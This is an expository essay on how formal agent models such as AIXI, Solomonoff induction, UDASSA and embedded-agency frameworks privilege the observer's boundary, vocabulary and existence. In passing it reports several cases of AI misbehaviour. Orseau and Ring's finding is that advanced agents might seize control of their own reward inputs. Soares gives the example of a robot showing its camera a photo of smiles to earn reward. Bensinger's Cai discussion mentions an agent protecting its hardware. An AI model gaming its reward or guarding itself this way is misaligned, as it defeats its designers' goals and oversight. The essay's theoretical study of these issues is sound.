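# The Problem of Privilege in Formal Models of Agents

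## Agents, observations and simplicity priors

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that observes its surroundings, learns about them and acts. Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and the philosophy of induction use such models to work out how an ideal agent would learn and choose. Most models describe the world through a single agent's actions and observations, which gives that agent a privilege that no observer has in physics. This privilege affects which hypotheses count as simple and what the agent believes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an essay on a theory meant to remove it, calls the difficulty "the problem of privilege".

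A robot whose camera goes black, perhaps because the lights failed or someone put the cap back on the lens, needs a theory to predict the next image. The theory could be a rule about pixels that takes all the images so far and gives the probability of each possible next one. It could also be about particles, with the black image as a distant effect of something that happened between the lamp and the lens. The event is very easy to describe in terms of pixels, since every value is zero. It is much harder to describe in terms of particles, because the description has to pick out the atoms that make up the sensor and then cover the enormous number of arrangements of matter that leave the sensor dark. Physicists look for short laws about particles, but in the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, the hypotheses are rules about pixels.

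### The agent and its environment

The standard set-up starts from a list of possible actions and a list of possible observations. At each time step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation, usually with a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to maximize its total over time. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) illustrates this with a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. The observations are camera images and microphone signals. The actions drive a loudspeaker and the limb motors, and the reward combines the robot's battery level and the condition of its body with praise or punishment from a teacher.

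The history at step *t* is everything that has passed through these channels so far: $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}$. A policy, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it, is a function from the history to the agent's next action. An environment works in the other direction. It takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next observation:

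$$\mu(o_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}\, a_t)$$

Where there are rewards, $o_t$ stands for the observation and the reward together. The environment can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't use actions that the agent has yet to take. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give what they call the simplest possible case, a world with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the agent's reward is the bit it has just output. The environment of a robot walking through a city is the same kind of object, but vastly larger.

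An environment in this sense does not have to describe lamps, rooms or atoms. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same point about prediction in general, where a complete hypothesis is a probability distribution over observations and need not specify an underlying mechanism.

A Cartesian model divides the world into an agent and an environment that exchange only actions and observations. The name alludes to Descartes, who separated mind from matter. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the model with a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, whereas a real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025),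 single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, typically assumes this separation.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

An agent that does not know its environment needs more than the ability to plan. It also needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. One option is a simplicity prior, which gives higher probability to environments with shorter descriptions.

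*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. The phrase "a thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first. The second is random, and its shortest complete description is about as long as the number itself. ("A random thousand-digit number" is not a complete description, because it fits a great many numbers.) The formal definition replaces English with programs for a fixed universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x*. Similarly, for an environment *μ*, *K(μ)* is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in *μ*.

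A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest description, and the usual choice is $2^{-K}$. Every extra bit halves the weight. Take one hypothesis of 100 bits and another of 110. The odds between them, before any evidence, are

$$\frac{2^{-100}}{2^{-110}} = 2^{10} = 1024$$

to one in favour of the shorter. Evidence can overturn this. Suppose the robot sees ten images in a row that the longer hypothesis predicted with certainty and to which the shorter one gave a probability of one half each. The odds are now level, and after ten more such images the longer hypothesis leads by 1,024 to one.

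But if both hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything the robot sees, the odds stay at 1,024 to one however long it watches. The two hypotheses can still give different probabilities to what follows an event that has never happened yet, such as the first time the camera goes black, and the robot has only its prior to decide between them. The choice of language for the descriptions therefore matters even to an agent with a lot of data.

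The lengths also depend on the machine *U*. For any string, however complicated, someone could build a universal machine on which that string has complexity 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes using a "natural" machine, one with no such bias built in, and assumes that a short program on one natural machine can always interpret the programs of another. A string's complexity on two natural machines then differs by at most the length of the interpreter. The weakness, which the treatise acknowledges, is that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

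The privilege of the observer is a separate problem from this looseness in the choice of machine. Changing the machine keeps the same hypotheses and alters their lengths by a bounded amount. Whether a program has to output pixels or the positions of particles determines what the hypotheses describe, and that choice would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

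In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field of algorithmic information theory, turned the preference for short programs into a general method of prediction. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a brief guide to the field, presents the method through coin flips. If *U* runs a program written by tossing a fair coin, *M(x)* is the probability that the output starts with the string *x*. Each program of length ℓ has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so *M(x)* is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output starts with *x*. The probability that the next symbol is *a*, given the data *x* so far, is *M(xa)* divided by *M(x)*. Programs that conflict with the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

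If a computable process *μ* generates the data, the total error of the method's predictions over unlimited time is at most *K(μ)* ln 2. When the process is deterministic, the error at each step is one minus the probability the method gave to the symbol that came next. Each bit in the description of *μ* adds about 0.69 to this bound, so a process of 100 bits has a bound of about 69. The bound is small if the description is a compact law of nature, and larger if the description has to include a good deal more.

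Solomonoff induction only watches. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, also acts. Its rule for choosing the action at step *k*, for an agent whose life ends at step *m*, fits on one line:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{q\in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q)$$

Here *Q* is the set of programs that, given the agent's past actions, output exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. *R(π, q)* is the total reward from step *k* to step *m* if the agent follows policy *π* and program *q* supplies the responses. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff's *M*. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that AIXI extends *M* by including actions. The agent takes the action that the winning policy $\pi^*$ prescribes for the present history. To find that policy, AIXI works back from the end of its life, and at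 each step it averages over what the environment might return and then picks the best action. It therefore takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, where the expectation runs over all programs consistent with the history, under this weighting.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs, of 100 and 110 bits, remain consistent with its history. Under the simplicity prior, the shorter program has a probability of 1024/1025 and the longer one 1/1025. Pulling a lever brings a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise, while leaving it alone brings 500 if the longer program is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is about 0.999 for pulling the lever and 0.49 for leaving it alone, so AIXI pulls it. If the reward of 500 were 2,000 instead, the expected reward for leaving the lever alone would be about 1.95, and AIXI would not pull it.

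AIXI is not computable, so nobody can run it as defined. Hutter, who invented it, reports that a cut-down approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules, but the model's main use is as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as, by definition, the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. That measure is not computable either. AIXI is also an entirely Cartesian model, and Wyeth and Hutter call it "a Cartesian dualist".

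### From a physical theory to an environment

Any computable physical theory can serve as the core of one of AIXI's hypotheses, but it must first be rewritten to take actions as input and give observations as output. The theory itself has only states and laws that turn each state into the next. At every step, the rewritten program must convert the robot's action into a physical change, such as voltages in the motors of an arm. It then runs the laws forward, finds the camera's sensor in the resulting state, and converts the electric charges there into pixel values.

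The code for the conversions at either end is the bridge rule, or bridge hypothesis: the part of a hypothesis that translates physical states into an agent's observations, and its actions back into physical states. The length of the whole program is roughly the length of the laws, plus that of the starting state, plus that of the bridge rule. (A cleverer program might save something by merging the parts.)

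Suppose a toy world has a million cells, each on or off, and a law that takes 100 bits to write down. The robot's camera has a single pixel, which shows the state of one cell, and the robot acts by setting another. Naming one cell among a million takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is slightly over a million. The bridge rule has to name both cells, so it needs about 40 bits, which cuts the prior weight of the hypothesis by a factor of $2^{40}$, or roughly a trillion. For a real robot, the rule would also have to specify how charge in a piece of silicon becomes a number on a brightness scale, and keep track of that silicon as the robot moves.

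If two physical theories of the same robot need bridge rules of similar length, those rules hardly change the ratio between the theories' weights. The more troubling comparison is between a physical theory and the same theory with an exception added. Once a program contains the translation into pixels, it can specify an all-black image in a few bits, and critics trace several faults of Cartesian models to this.

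The action half of the bridge rule overrides the physical laws. In the robot's actual physics, the state of its processor determines the currents in its motors. The environment instead takes these currents as outside input, and the program overwrites the values the laws would have produced. In the toy world, one cell in a million departs from the law at every step.

### Boundary, vocabulary and existence

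A Cartesian model assumes that the agent exists, that it has a given boundary, and that simplicity is measured in a given vocabulary. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions all three assumptions among the differences between a Cartesian agent and a physicalist one, which treats itself as just another part of the universe. The assumptions should have separate names because a theory can drop one and keep the others.

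The privilege of boundary is the fixed line between agent and environment. The robot's processor is part of the agent, the lens cap is part of the environment, and no observation can change this division. Wyeth and Hutter describe the assumption as nothing in the environment overwriting the agent's policy. Such a model cannot properly represent an engineer altering the processor or a memory chip failing.

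The privilege of vocabulary concerns the prior. A hypothesis counts as simple if a short program can turn actions into observations, so the black image is a simple event and the lens cap a complicated one. This privilege can remain even when the boundary between agent and world is lost. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that blurs the boundary by treating the agent's actions as output of the same rules that generate its observations, but its hypotheses are still programs for strings of actions and observations. A model could also keep the boundary without this privilege if it weighed physical theories by the length of their laws alone, without counting bridge rules, and still connected the robot to the world through two fixed channels.

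The privilege of existence is harder to notice. Solomonoff induction has no actions, but it still assumes that there is a stream of data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter allow the interaction to end after finitely many steps, but a universe in which nobody ever built the robot corresponds at best to a program with no output, which the first camera image rules out. Suppose robots turn up on many planets in one cosmology and almost never in another. Once each cosmology comes with a bridge rule leading to this robot's camera, the stream of images is taken as given in both. The first cosmology then gains no probability from making robots common, except insofar as that makes this one easier to locate, even though the robot's existence looks like evidence for it.

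## Adding the observer's location to a theory of the universe, up to 2012

A physicist's theory of everything would specify the starting state of the universe and the laws by which it changes, but not an observer. On its own, such a theory cannot predict the robot's next camera image, because the camera could be anywhere. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore pairs each theory with a second program that picks out the observer, and judges the pair by its total length.

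Hutter arrives at this through a history of world models. A small child thinks it is the centre of everything, so it has no trouble locating itself. Astronomers put the Earth at the centre, then the Sun, and then made the Sun one star among billions. These steps made the observer's place less obvious, but the gain in predictive power far outweighed that loss. Hutter argues that the gains end somewhere among the theories of many universes, and that the largest of these theories predict nothing.

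### A universe that contains every string

Suppose the robot's complete record, past and future, is a string of *n* bits. Now take a universe that consists of all the *n*-bit strings in numerical order. For *n* = 3 it is

$$000\;\;001\;\;010\;\;011\;\;100\;\;101\;\;110\;\;111$$

The program for this universe only has to count, so it needs a short routine and the value of *n*. Even for a record of a million bits, writing down *n* takes only about 20 bits. The universe contains everything that will ever happen to the robot, so in one sense the program is a perfect theory of everything. But the universe also contains every possible continuation of the robot's record so far, exactly once each, so the theory gives no reason to expect one image rather than another.

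The robot could not predict anything without knowing which string is its own. Counting from zero, the string 101 is number 5, which is 101 in binary, so the string's address is the string itself. A million-bit record therefore has a million-bit address, and a program for the universe plus that address is slightly longer than a program that just prints the record.

Hutter's own version is an endless string made by joining the natural numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). If our universe has a finite history, that history appears somewhere in the string, but locating it requires quoting all of it. Hal Finney had raised a similar problem ten years earlier in a mailing list post, *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999). He wrote that a trivial counting program eventually creates every pattern, including patterns identical to our minds, so perhaps we should conclude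 that we are the product of such a program.

A record that follows laws can have a shorter address. If 10,000 bits of physics generate the record's million bits, the program that locates the observer can run this physics and compute the address from the result. But the address then contains the physics, so the counting universe adds nothing to the description.

### The shortest pair of programs

In Hutter's notation, *q* is the program for the universe and *s* is the program for the observer. *q* outputs the whole history of the universe as one long string, and *s* reads that string and outputs the observations *o*:

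$$U(s, U(q)) = o$$

Among the pairs that reproduce all past observations exactly, his rule selects the one with the smallest value of

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

and uses it to predict the future ones. For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term, $|\log_2 P(o)|$, which is the number of bits it takes to record how chance turned out. Ten fair coin flips add ten bits.

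In a universe like ours, the observer's address is short. Hutter estimates very roughly that 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so the Sun's place in a list of them by date of birth takes 75 bits. The Earth's place among the eight planets takes 3 bits and one person's place among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. The address adds less than 1% even to the shortest version. The whole of *s* must be longer than the address, because it also has to turn matter into a stream of data, as a bridge rule does. Hutter includes the observer's powers of perception in *s* but doesn't estimate their length.

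The same sum applies to the old dispute about the planets. An Earth-centred model describes their movements more or less as astronomers see them, so its *s* is short. A Sun-centred model has a simpler *q*, but its *s* must convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits in *q* than the conversion added to *s*. (In practice the Earth-centred model also makes more errors, and correcting them takes further bits.)

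The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a multiverse that contains every computable universe. This multiverse does much better than the universe of all strings, because an observer can find the right universe by naming the program *q* that generates it. The total is only a constant number of bits above the total for *q* alone.

Hutter also uses this multiverse to justify the preference for short programs. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some enormous length *L*. Adding unread bits to the end of an *l*-bit program doesn't change its output, so about $2^{L-l}$ of the programs are longer versions of it. A 100-bit program has 1,024 times as many longer versions as a 110-bit program, which is the ratio that the simplicity prior gives. The derivation covers only an observer who sees the whole universe. For observers who see only part of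 it, Hutter assumes that *s* is random as well.

Hutter's proposal drops the privilege of boundary. The observer is a process inside the world, and *s* can locate it anywhere. The observer only watches, so nothing overrides the laws, but the proposal therefore has no account of action.

The rule keeps the privilege of vocabulary. The laws in *q* concern the universe, but a pair qualifies only if it outputs the observer's data, and every bit of *s* counts toward the total length. Together, *q* and *s* amount to one program for the observations. Conversely, any program that prints the observations can serve as *s* if *q* describes a universe of all zeros. The smallest total is therefore the Kolmogorov complexity of the observations, up to a constant, and the rule prefers much the same predictions as Solomonoff's method. Hutter suggests that a non-trivial *q* in the best pair might be evidence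 for an objective reality. It would be weak evidence, since moving the laws from *q* into *s* changes the total by at most a constant, which depends on the choice of machine.

Hutter also keeps the privilege of existence, because he assumes from the start that there is a single growing sequence of observations. A universe that never produces the observer therefore cannot be a candidate.

### UDASSA: weighting experiences by their descriptions

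Hutter's rule is for one observer choosing which theory to believe, whereas an older proposal, UDASSA, gives a weight to every observer's experience. Wei Dai proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. According to *UDASSA*, a set of notes on the proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, describes the distribution as the theory's account of what exists and the assumption as roughly its account of what we can know.

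The universal distribution is nearly the same as Solomonoff's *M*. It gives each string *x* a weight, or measure, equal to the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs *p* that output exactly *x*, which is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The relevant strings encode observer-moments, which are pieces of conscious experience too brief to contain any noticeable change. A snapshot of the brain in some standard format would turn an observer-moment into bits. Under the self-selection assumption, a person should reason as if their present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probability proportional to its measure.

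In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney expects most of the measure of observers like us to come from programs with two parts. One part creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other selects an observer for output. This is the same division as Hutter's *q* and *s*. A program that specified a brain directly, without creating a universe, would be far longer and have far less weight.

### Copies and addresses

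Under UDASSA, exact copies of an experience add to its measure. Suppose the shortest description that locates a certain experience is 1,000 bits long. If a second copy exists elsewhere and has an equally long description, the sum gains another term of $2^{-1000}$ and the measure of the experience doubles. About a thousand such copies increase the measure as much as shortening the description by 10 bits would. This is consistent with the approximation $2^{-K(x)}$, which uses only the shortest description, because by a theorem that Hutter also relies on, a string with a great many long programs must also have a shorter one.

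The idea that copies count was there from the beginning. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, held that two computers running the same AI program independently should contribute twice as much to the measure of conscious experience as one. He then asked about a second computer that copies the first one's state after every operation. UDASSA seems to count this computer too, because a short program can read the same string out of its memory.

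Observers who are hard to locate have less measure. *UDASSA* compares two people on Earth, whose descriptions share the same laws of physics and differ only in their addresses. If one address is *k* bits longer, the person with the shorter address has $2^k$ times the measure. Someone walking through a park would gain and lose measure as their coordinates became simpler or more complicated, without feeling any more or less real. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), Dai accepts that the theory may imply that, all else being equal, people should want a unique and easily found arrow pointing at them. He adds that building one might not be worth the resources.

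Quantum mechanics makes the addresses much longer. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, so an observer's description must also name the branch. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* objects that each branch is such a tiny fraction of the whole that the observer's measure from this kind of universe seems to be essentially zero. But a theory with one world and real chance has a similar problem, because the description must still include the random outcomes, as in the third term of Hutter's formula. The objection therefore does not clearly favour one world over many.

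The penalty for long addresses also helps with an infinite universe, which might contain infinitely many observers. No probability distribution can give all of them the same positive weight, but weights of about $2^{-K}$ for their addresses have a finite sum. *UDASSA* contrasts this with a rule that weights each universe by its simplicity and then treats all the observers inside it equally, which fails when there are infinitely many.

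The drawback is that probabilities can depend on details of coding. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. If all three possible wakings have descriptions of the same length, heads has a probability of 1/3. If one bit identifies the coin's result and a second bit is needed to distinguish the two tails wakings, the heads waking has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking has a weight of 1/4, so heads has a probability of 1/2. *UDASSA* does not settle which coding is right.

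### Why Dai gave it up

Dai eventually turned against his own proposal. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagines a prisoner whose mind runs as a computer simulation. His captor rolls a ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner. The captor then asks the prisoner and any copies whether the die landed on 0, and they must all give the same answer. A correct answer wins financial support for the prisoner's family. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 prisoners, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. UDASSA gives 0 a probability of 0.91, which suggests answering "yes". Dai would answer "no", because that supports the family in nine outcomes out of ten.

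A defender could accept 0.91 and still answer "no", since 91 correct prisoners win support for only one family. So the example counts against using the measure of an experience as betting odds, but less clearly against the measure itself. Dai concludes that decisions should depend on the measures of the outcomes they affect. These measures can express how much a person cares about each outcome, in which case they need not be objective.

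His other objections concern the distribution. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, sees no reason why one of them should be the measure of what exists. Finney had made a related point in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), that if description length decides whether something is conscious, someone has to choose a machine, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one over another. This arbitrariness is a more serious problem here than in prediction, because the weights are supposed to be facts about the world. Dai also worries that an AI built on UDASSA could never come to believe in anything non-computable, whatever evidence it saw.

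UDASSA drops the privilege of boundary, because an observer is just a pattern that some program can extract from a universe. The privilege of vocabulary remains, though it no longer belongs to a single observer. A universe matters only through short programs that output someone's experience, so the length of the part that selects that experience still counts.

UDASSA does not assume that any particular observer exists, but it does assume that some observer does. It draws at random only from observer-moments, so a universe without observers gets no support. A cosmology with a thousand exact copies of the robot's present experience supports that experience about a thousand times as strongly as a cosmology with one, if all the copies are equally easy to find. Solomonoff's sum already contains this bonus for copies, but UDASSA makes it explicit.

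### An agent that the environment computes

Neither Hutter's observer nor an observer-moment acts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wanted a theory of agents that act and are still part of the world. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls Orseau and Ring's earlier result that some advanced agents would maximize their rewards by taking direct control of their inputs. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start from the usual exchange of actions and observations and remove it in two stages.

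One model places the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step, the agent proposes the code it will run next, and the environment returns the code it will actually run, which may be different. Such an agent can predict that engineers will update its software, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. However, for every reward-seeking agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1, so no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment.

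At this stage an outside machine with unlimited power still runs the code. Orseau and Ring then give that job to the environment as well, which leaves no separate actions or observations. All that remains is a sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$, where $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial code and each later $\pi_t$ is what the environment has turned it into. The value of a sequence so far is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

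and the best agent is the initial code with the highest value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

Here *ρ* gives the probability of each next state, *u* is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ determine how much each step matters. $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ is the set of initial programs of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits. This formula selects a program once, before anything happens, whereas AIXI's rule selects a new action at every step. The environment carries out all the agent's later "decisions", which enter the formula only through *ρ*.

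Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent is initially a square of cells, and a pattern in the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose only the next two steps matter, each with weight ½. A program whose heart survives each step with probability 0.9 has a value of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.855. A program whose heart is certain to survive the first step and has an even chance of surviving the second has a value of 0.75, so the first program is better.

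The prior and the utility function both come from the designers. Because humans do not know the true environment, Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of *ρ* as a universal prior biased with whatever relevant knowledge we have. The utility function and the weights are part of the definition of *V*, and the best agent's code need not represent either. The limit $\tilde{l}$ is also set by the designers, as the number of bits that "we, as programmers" are ready to use. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment, but the formula evaluates the agent from the programmers' position. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adapted the theory to people, with $\pi_t$ as an encoding of a person's brain and a utility that depends only on its present state. This simplifies the notation, but the utility function is still an input to the formula.

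Of the three privileges, the boundary privilege applies only at the start. The designers decide which bits make up $\pi_1$, and the environment can then rewrite the agent, spread it over other cells or destroy it. Setting the automaton's initial cells breaks none of its laws, whereas AIXI's actions override the physics at every step.

The role of vocabulary depends on how the designers define the later $\pi_t$, which Orseau and Ring describe as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. If the window shows only the agent's memory, *ρ* is a distribution over the contents of that memory instead of over camera images. The window can also cover the entire environment, in which case the hypotheses are about the state of the whole world and the agent's own vocabulary has no special standing, although the designers must still choose a code for those states.

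Orseau and Ring's framework guarantees that the agent exists at the first step, but not at later ones. They point out that the framework makes it possible to ask which environments would most probably have produced a given agent, a question that cannot arise when a model assumes the agent exists. They do not try to answer it, and their formula places $\pi_1$ in every world that *ρ* covers, including worlds where nobody would have built it.

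## Agents as parts of the world they predict, from 2013

In Orseau and Ring's theory, the designers supply the probabilities of everything the world might do to their agent. An agent that has to learn about its world must work out such probabilities from its own data, while its computations run inside that world. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) called this open problem naturalised induction and wrote that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

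### A predictor of coloured fields

Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that sees four coloured fields at a time and has to predict the next four. The colours are cyan, magenta and yellow, and so far Cai has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai believes that its world is a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or grey, which change according to fixed laws. Cai itself is the black tile in the centre. Tiles do not affect each other diagonally, so Cai can sense only four of them, and it takes the four colours it senses to represent the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

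Cai can't predict a colour from this alone, because the grid contains no cyan. Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, a bridge rule that the agent can doubt and revise. Bensinger describes two complete hypotheses that fit the data.

Hypothesis A has complicated physics but a simple bridge, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. In its physics, neighbouring white and grey tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless a third neighbour is also white. Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping of white and grey, and makes up for the missing rules with an exception in its bridge, where a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

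The hypotheses differ in how they explain the third group of colours, where the northern field is cyan. Under A, the northern tile had turned black, while under B it was grey and only looked the way black tiles look. Running the laws forward by one step also gives different results, CYCM under A and CMCM under B.

Before the next observation, the choice between them depends on how much a complicated bridge should count against a hypothesis. A simplicity prior over whole programs treats a bit saved in the bridge the same as a bit saved in the rest of the program. Bensinger does not say how to weigh the two, but he warns against both extremes. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, the agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the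 world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states, which is the most extreme form of the privilege of vocabulary.

Cai would still need the bridge if it imagined cyan, yellow and magenta tiles instead, because it would have to connect the cyan tile in its theory with the cyan field in its experience. Even an AI that could read its visual field as binary digits and look at its own transistors under a microscope would have to decide whether a positive voltage was a 1 or a 0. Its designers could fix the bridge rule in advance, but they would have to be certain how the machine's perceptions arise from physics, and the rule might fail if someone changed the hardware.

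### Hardware that the predictor cannot represent

Cai's picture of itself must be wrong, because a single tile with three possible states can't do Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world has much more detail than Cai thinks. A Cartesian agent in effect assumes that its reasoning happens outside the grid and the tiles only send it colours.

This leads the agent to make mistakes about its own body. It might predict that an anvil will land on the central tile and still expect to see colours afterwards. It also cannot represent a pill that erases its memory, or an operation that makes it experience its surroundings as smells, because these change it without acting through its senses. Its programmers could train it to avoid the sights that usually come before such accidents, but they would have to think of every accident in advance. An agent that knew which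 tiles carried out its reasoning could work out that it should protect them.

The anvil is the less convincing of these examples. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop printing, so in some hypotheses the colours end when the anvil lands. But Cai has never seen its own data end, so the relative weight of these programs and otherwise identical ones that keep printing depends only on its prior. The memory pill is a harder case for a Cartesian model. An agent that had taken it would choose its later actions differently, whereas AIXI plans as if it will follow its chosen policy to the end.

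An agent's knowledge of its own hardware can also be evidence about the rest of the world. Bensinger gives the example of an AI that can sense how much memory it is using, and can therefore infer that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory.

### The problem Soares set

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to state the problem of naturalised induction as exactly as Solomonoff had stated that of ordinary induction. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that a problem of this kind needs a set of environments, a score for the agent's predictions in each environment, and a distribution over the environments.

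Solomonoff's problem has all of these. The environments are Turing machines that print bits. Let $M_t$ be the bit that machine *M* prints at step *t*, and let $A_t$ be the probability that agent *A* gave to a 1 at that step. The agent's score on *M* is

$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \bigl[M_t \log A_t + (1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\bigr]$$

and its overall score is

$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

where ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M*'s description in bits. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that always answers "one half" loses 1 point per step. An agent that gives 0.9 to the bit that appears loses only about 0.15.

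The naturalised problem is to find the corresponding score for an agent that its environment computes. Soares does not have a formula for this score. He points out that almost no Turing machine contains a given agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set of environments should also include the real universe, whose laws may be very different from present-day physics.

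Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. It could build a better sensor, or it could make its surroundings more monotonous, and it isn't clear whether either should improve its score. The distribution should favour simple worlds, but Soares thinks it may be hard to define simplicity for "possible realities". He finds little help in Orseau and Ring's theory, where the designers have to supply *ρ*. Wyeth and Hutter later criticised the theory for a different reason, arguing that it assumes too little to be a useful account of intelligence.

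One of Soares's suggestions is to test each agent only on the worlds that contain it. This would drop the privilege of boundary but keep the privilege of existence, since the agent would exist in every world it is tested on. Soares hopes that a full solution would show how the fact that a reasoner exists should affect its beliefs.

Size is another obstacle. Solomonoff's method simulates every possible environment, so it is larger than any of them. If it is limited to programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps between observations, simulating them all still takes more than *t* steps. The world that contains the predictor must then also run for more than *t* steps between observations. That world is not among the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor, in Soares's words, "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

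Soares then asks how an embedded agent should act, and describes a game that AIXI's framework cannot express. A box contains ten prizes. The action *P* takes one prize and the action *X* takes all ten, but working out how to do *X* requires a huge amount of computation. If the agent's processor gets too hot, a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of every prize. Two robots could therefore both perform *X* and receive different rewards, 10 if the processor stayed cool and 0 if it overheated. In AIXI's framework, the environment receives only the agent's action, so the reward cannot depend on the processor's temperature.

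The agent's goals raise the problem of vocabulary again. If a robot's reward depends on smiling faces in its camera images, it can get the reward by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. Soares would prefer a goal about the world itself, such as the amount of diamond, measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four others. But then the designers need a way to find those atoms in whatever program the agent uses to model the world, even if that program describes matter in unfamiliar terms. This bridge from physics to the goal is similar to the one Cai needs from physics to its sensations.

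### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant call their video game player Alexei, and contrast him with Emmy, who "is playing real life". Alexei can compare what his game would return for different button presses. Emmy is part of her world, so her choice is one of the facts about it. Since she makes only one choice, it isn't obvious what it means to say that it was better than the ones she didn't make.

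Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. If she knows herself so well that she is certain she won't take the $10, the usual formula for conditional probability gives

$$P(\text{gets } \$10 \mid \text{takes } \$10) = \frac{P(\text{takes } \$10 \text{ and gets } \$10)}{P(\text{takes } \$10)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined.

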